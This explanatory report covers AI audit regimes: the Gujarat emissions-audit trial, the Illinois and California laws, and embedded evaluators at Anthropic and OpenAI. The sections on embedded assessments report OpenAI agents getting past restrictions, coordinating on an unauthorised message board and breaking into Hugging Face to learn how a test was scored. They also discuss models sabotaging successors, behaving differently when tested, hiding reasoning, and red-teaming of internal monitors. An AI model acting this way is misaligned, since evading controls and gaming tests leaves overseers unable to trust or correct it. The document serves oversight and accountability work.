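Auditors under the ordinary rules tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. This reduction was modest, but it shows that honest audits changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator knew.

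Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common fund pays them. The common fund probably explains part of the improvement, but the researchers who ran the trial introduced the new rules together, so the results can't separate its effect from that of auditors knowing that someone might repeat their measurements.

The trial also doesn't settle the dispute over third parties, because every auditor in it was a third party in the ordinary sense. It compared auditors the plant had chosen with auditors it had not, and found a very large difference. It offers no direct evidence on internal auditors. An employer could reasonably conclude that an outside audit does little good if the software company picks the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

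Some of the Gujarat method would work well for the CV tool. Like smoke, name bias can be measured and could be given a limit. A second tester could rerun the same 300 pairs of CVs in an afternoon. An industry body could collect fees from all makers of hiring tools and assign auditors at random.

The Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to the companies building the most capable AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough interchangeable auditors to assign them by lot, but there are few frontier developers and few people who can examine them. There is also no agreed limit for a quality such as safety culture, and no instrument that gives two auditors the same reading. A regulator could still pay frontier auditors from a common fund and have a second team repeat part of their work. If the two teams disagreed, the regulator would be less sure than the Gujarat researchers were about which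 was right.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by a firm the developer hires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires each of these developers to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

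The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work, so Cen and Alur would call this an external audit. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The audit provision doesn't require the developer to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the company other services.

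The rules on access are stronger. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published under the law. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Because the auditor has a legal right to the documents, it doesn't have to please the developer to see them, which reduces the usual trade-off between access and independence. The developer could still argue about what is "reasonably necessary".

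The audit is narrower than a full assessment of safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, and assesses its internal controls in detail. One of the main requirements is that the developer publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes this framework itself, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a company with a loose framework could pass.

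Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law gives the auditor no role in checking the redactions, whereas METR had the opportunity to check Anthropic's when it reviewed the company's sabotage report in 2025. According to Levi and colleagues, violations, which include failing to have an audit, carry fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first and up to $3 million for each later one.

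### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California enacted two related laws in September 2026, one regulating auditors and the other setting up a process for recognising expert organisations. Neither requires a company to have its AI audited.

Summaries of the first law, AB 1405, disagree about whom it covers. According to a law firm's alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, people and organisations "offering or conducting AI audits" must register, which seems to include all AI auditors. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the bill covered only audits that a state law required an independent third party to carry out. The analysis was accurate for the bill as introduced, but legislators later changed the definition.

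The enacted text, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters in *AB 1405* (2026), falls between the two. It defines a "covered AI audit" as any audit, compulsory or voluntary, of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

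If the software company does business in California, a firm that audits its controls for complying with the state's discrimination law would have to register. A firm that checks only whether the company gives the 14 days' notice of updates required by its contract would not have to register, provided no state law requires that notice. Someone who runs 300 pairs of CVs through the tool out of curiosity probably wouldn't have to either, because they are testing the tool, not auditing the company's controls.

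The law is less clear about in-house auditors. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", so the third party here is the auditor's client. An employee who audits the employer's own controls doesn't seem to fit that definition. But the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit doesn't mention outsiders. Read literally, the law could forbid a company's compliance team from doing an audit for which it can't register. Legislators probably didn't intend that, and the agency can clarify the matter by regulation.

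Registered auditors must avoid interests and relationships that could be expected to impair their independence, though they may accept reasonable pay for the audit. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the auditee in the previous 12 months. The people doing the audit may not negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the rules would also have stopped auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards.

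The second law, SB 813, is about "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish the criteria for recognising them by 1 January 2028. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the organisation's conclusions. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and under its text no developer has to use one of these organisations.

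Earlier drafts gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. In one, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In a later draft, a certified developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could rebut this. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. A lenient certifier can therefore no longer shield a careless company from its victims' claims, but much of the demand for certificates is gone too.

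The three laws answer the six questions differently:

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The developer | The law leaves it to the parties | The state recognises organisations, and a company may choose one |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Usually the client, at a reasonable rate | The assessed company may pay, whatever the result |
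| Who sets the scope? | The law, though the developer writes its own framework | The parties, within the state law concerned | The law leaves it open |
| Who controls access? | The auditor has a right to necessary materials | The company, but the auditor must report any material gaps | The company |
| Who publishes? | The developer, with redactions | Nobody has to, since the report goes to the auditee | Nobody has to publish findings, but the organisation reports yearly on its methods and funding |
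| Who faces penalties? | The developer | The auditor, who may lose registration and face referral to the Attorney General | The organisation, which may lose its recognition |

Illinois created a duty to buy audits but said fairly little about auditors. California regulated auditors, who must join a register, without requiring anyone to hire them. An audit firm could examine a frontier developer under the Illinois law without being on the Californian register, unless it also checked compliance with Californian law.

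### Whether registration came too early

Business groups argued that California was regulating a profession that barely exists. BSA, a software trade association, told the Assembly committee in a letter that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. BSA also opposed SB 813 as premature. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce witness warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

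The committee replied that many audit firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools, and that professional bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors offered certification. The New York law does show that a legal duty can create a supply of auditors, but the audits it required consisted mostly of calculating impact ratios, which is poor preparation for judging whether a company's controls work.

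A better reply is that the register doesn't open until 2029, a year after the state must publish its criteria under SB 813, and the agency has to convene working groups on standards in the meantime. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Each auditor must also file a procedure naming the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its own accuracy. Customers could compare these procedures, and researchers could see which standards auditors rely on, before the state tries to choose among them. Waiting for finished standards would leave buyers with less information in the years when they most need it.

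BSA also worries about fragmentation. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes BSA's view that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating a separate regime. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California bills, but OpenAI would prefer federal rules and Anthropic has asked Congress for national standards. SB 813 partly addresses the concern by directing the agency to consider existing standards and align with them where practicable. A frontier developer could still need one audit for Illinois and different ones for other states.

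The Chamber's warning about distrust is the hardest to answer, because registration isn't accreditation. The agency collects information and can remove an auditor for misconduct, but the law doesn't require an auditor to pass an examination or prove its competence before registering. In the 2022 survey, formal accreditation ranked in the bottom three of 13 possible regulations, though the survey's authors recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors.

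Customers may mistake registration for an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertisements for covered audits, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement appears on the agency's website. An employer looking for an auditor in 2029 will probably see the number before the statement. The employer would learn more from the auditor's filed procedure, even though the auditor may redact trade secrets.

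## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, people from another organisation examine an AI developer with employee-like access to its systems, records and staff. Supporters hope this will ease the usual trade-off between how much examiners can see and how freely they can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have started voluntarily letting outside evaluators into their offices. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to read a frontier developer's documents, but not before 2028.

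### Why evaluators moved inside

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models by sending them requests through an external interface and reading the answers. Someone could test the CV tool the same way and learn whether applicants' names affect their scores. But they would not discover that the software company's engineers use an AI agent with permission to rewrite the scoring code, or that nobody reads the alerts the agent sets off.

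*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), an essay by Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model sabotaged its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every agent. Third, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators inside the company can reduce this last problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work.

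OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which made the first two reasons hard to ignore. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the development of more capable models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators so that others could verify the slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

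Placing outside evaluators inside companies is new mainly to AI. In a paper from the research institute GovAI, Charnock and colleagues point out that outside examiners already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

### The first three assessments

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that its staff member David Rein spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that monitor and restrict Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its employees answered his questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

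Rein also produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks, which could help test later versions of the monitoring. But one person examined only part of the system over three weeks, so other weaknesses may remain.

The second case was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test rather than stealing the answers.

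No one could have learned this by sending requests to a finished model. Even so, the investigators had much less access than an employee might. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI had locked away the main model's weights after the incident, which may be why they could not query it. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

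In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Kaufman, the latter from Redwood, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They wanted to know what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could, in principle, disable or evade the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. METR published their account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), in late October.

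METR's evaluators wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), the exercise uncovered several new weaknesses. OpenAI has since said it fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. When evaluators leave after three weeks, someone has to arrange a second visit to check whether the company solved the problems.

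### What the companies agreed to in the autumn

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

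Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Amodei's September proposal allowed redactions for security, legal privilege or proprietary information, but not simply because a finding was unfavourable. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

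In September, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Two of the organisations published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

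| Evaluator and host | Question | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What risks do Anthropic's models and practices pose? | Six people with employee-like access; Amodei has committed to a continuing arrangement | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to undermine human control, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
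| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, covering released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement-learning run? | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its work and monitoring records | METR publishes, subject to redaction |
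| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Researchers use Goodfire's software to study the model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. This makes sense if a report describes a security hole that an intruder or a rogue agent could use, but is harder to justify if it describes managers ignoring a warning.

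Apollo faces an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned at lunch that colleagues switch off a monitor when it slows their work, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it withhold one kind of evidence.

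In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

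The restriction on what Transluce can publish about unreleased models may matter more. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so a similar model could perform badly in Transluce's tests without the public learning of it. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see them.

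### How the agreements compare with outside recommendations

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce, who have a stake in the terms. The autumn agreements meet some of the letter's five conditions better than others.

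| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control and have no ownership ties to the company, other significant business with it, or pay that depends on findings | METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to models | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's |
| Several organisations contribute different views and expertise | METR has company, though the others have less access | Four organisations take part |
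| Evaluators can be open about methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board; redactions are narrow and temporary | METR can say when redactions affect its conclusions | Apollo and Transluce can explain their limits; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and have secure funding | METR needs Anthropic's continued consent | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant more access |
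| Access matches that of senior employees doing similar work | Anthropic calls it "employee-like" | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contracting for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still improve OpenAI's safety, but its findings deserve less weight than those of an evaluator with no commercial interest.

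Charnock and colleagues approach the same problem through seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. Their paper recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. It also recommends that the company give evaluators any additional information they request, or explain to them its specific reason for refusing. The company should make a senior employee accountable for its response, then publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt and how.

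By this standard, Anthropic's arrangement does better on duration, because OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce's terms do well on refusals, because Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A company has more reason to grant requests when readers will see which ones it refused.

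Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions that restrict them, and the models' alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment, and the company has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. Controls and permissions get less attention, even though OpenAI's agents got past such restrictions before breaking into Hugging Face.

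### What METR published from inside Anthropic

The first findings from the new arrangement came on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, a developer could have much less time to notice and fix problems.

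METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and the public can't check METR's interpretation.

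A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluates Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR read both the private and public versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

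Anthropic's public statement could have left readers thinking that a doubling was still some way off, although it was not false. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out, which is a good argument for embedded access. Readers learned that METR disagreed with Anthropic's emphasis, but redactions kept them from seeing most of the evidence.

Evaluators don't always need to work inside a company to disagree with it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. That review came five months before the embedded arrangement began.

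### Testing a developer's claims

An evaluator with access to thousands of documents and millions of transcripts has to decide where to start. Apollo Research has argued that developers should have third parties either assess their training runs or verify the developers' own safety claims. In the pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

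1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect that reasoning.

An evaluator testing a claim must first decide what would count against it, whereas an ordinary red-teamer might just try to make a model misbehave and report what happened. For the first claim, Apollo could search the training records for tasks in which a model scored higher by disabling a safeguard. The evaluator can then report whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to decide.

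Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. For the second claim, Apollo can run its own tests, but the model may recognise them. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An embedded evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account could therefore see unusually cautious behaviour.

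The third claim is easier to refute than to establish, because one clear attempt would refute it. Suppose Apollo checked 300,000 randomly chosen records of agents' work and found no attempts. By the arithmetic for clean trials, the true rate could still be one in 100,000, so if the company's agents did ten million tasks a month, there could be 100 attempts a month. This assumes that the search detects every attempt. If it detects only half, the figure rises to 200.

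The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a search of the records that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model never tried anything. Setting out the claims together, as in a safety case, makes this dependence visible.

This approach brings testing closer to an audit, because the evaluator examines evidence against claims written beforehand and reports on each one. Its main weakness is that the developer has a strong interest in how the claims are worded. OpenAI could meet a claim about "strong" tests by defining "strong" loosely. Apollo will also need to decide how much a single minor case matters, much as a financial auditor decides what is material. The four claims also leave out many other ways a company could cause harm, such as failing to protect its model weights from theft.

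### Which of the four activities is it?

"Embedded" describes where evaluators work and what they can see, not whether their work is testing, assessment, audit or assurance. Rein spent three weeks testing at Anthropic. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was an assessment, because it aimed to explain what the agents had done rather than decide whether OpenAI had met a standard. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests, which resembles the "indirect verification" that Lam and colleagues recommend to auditors.

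METR's review of Anthropic's August report, like its 2025 review of the company's sabotage report, comes closest to assurance in the accountants' sense. It also used something like a criterion, the early-warning threshold, but METR concluded only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed that threshold. The evidence may not support a firmer conclusion, but readers can't compare this one across companies because it isn't one of a fixed set of outcomes.

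This work mostly lacks three things it would need to count as an audit, the first of which is fixed criteria. Apollo's four claims could become criteria if both sides defined the terms in advance, but much of the other work is defined only by topic. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it worked under. This will help readers judge the evaluation, but it doesn't settle how safe OpenAI's models need to be.

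Embedded evaluation also lacks a formal conclusion. Unlike an auditor, an embedded evaluator can publish a long and valuable report without reaching a finding on each point.

Finally, few people can hold the evaluator to account. An accounting firm might be sued over a false conclusion, but METR and Apollo would mostly lose reputation and perhaps future access. California's register of auditors won't open until 2029 and would cover only some of their work.

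More time and access don't fill these gaps, but they affect how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Transluce's six weeks of work would fit only the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, no matter how sensitive the records it reads.

Turning all embedded work into audits would be a mistake, because evaluators checking against fixed criteria might ignore an unexpected problem. Charnock and colleagues see the ability to follow up surprises as one benefit of embedding. A developer could let one team explore freely and have another audit the company each year against fixed criteria. The exploratory team's findings could then suggest new criteria for the next audit.

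### Capture, secrecy and cost

Critics worry that evaluators who work in a company's office will come to share its staff's views. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, imagines auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The worry has some support from other industries, where auditors have been found to be gentler with suppliers they have inspected before.

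But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents alone would be useless. Keeping evaluators away from staff would therefore reduce the risk of capture but also lose much of the benefit. Companies and evaluators could instead rotate staff, embed several organisations, and bar evaluators from taking a job at the company for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November is mildly reassuring, but it came only weeks into the arrangement, and capture would probably take longer.

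Companies fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Working on site can reduce the risk of leaks, because the company can keep sensitive files on its own machines and control what leaves the building. Outsiders fear that companies will use redactions to hide bad news. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei has promised not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a company could still remove the evidence behind that finding.

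Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to say whether redactions matter to the conclusions. METR did this in November, telling readers that redactions were a large problem for its conclusions. A time limit on redactions, which the AI Evaluator Forum has called for, would help more. Information about how a company sped up its research in 2026 may be of little use to competitors a few years later, and the company could then release it.

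The work also takes up employees' time and may delay other projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden. Finding evaluators is harder. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would require far more people than the six METR has at Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says access is only useful alongside expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

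Funding is part of the difficulty. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and let it use their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Refusing fees protects independence, but somebody else must then pay the evaluators' salaries. A common fund, like the one in the Gujarat trial, could support more evaluators. Each developer would still decide whom to admit, unless a law gave evaluators a right of entry.
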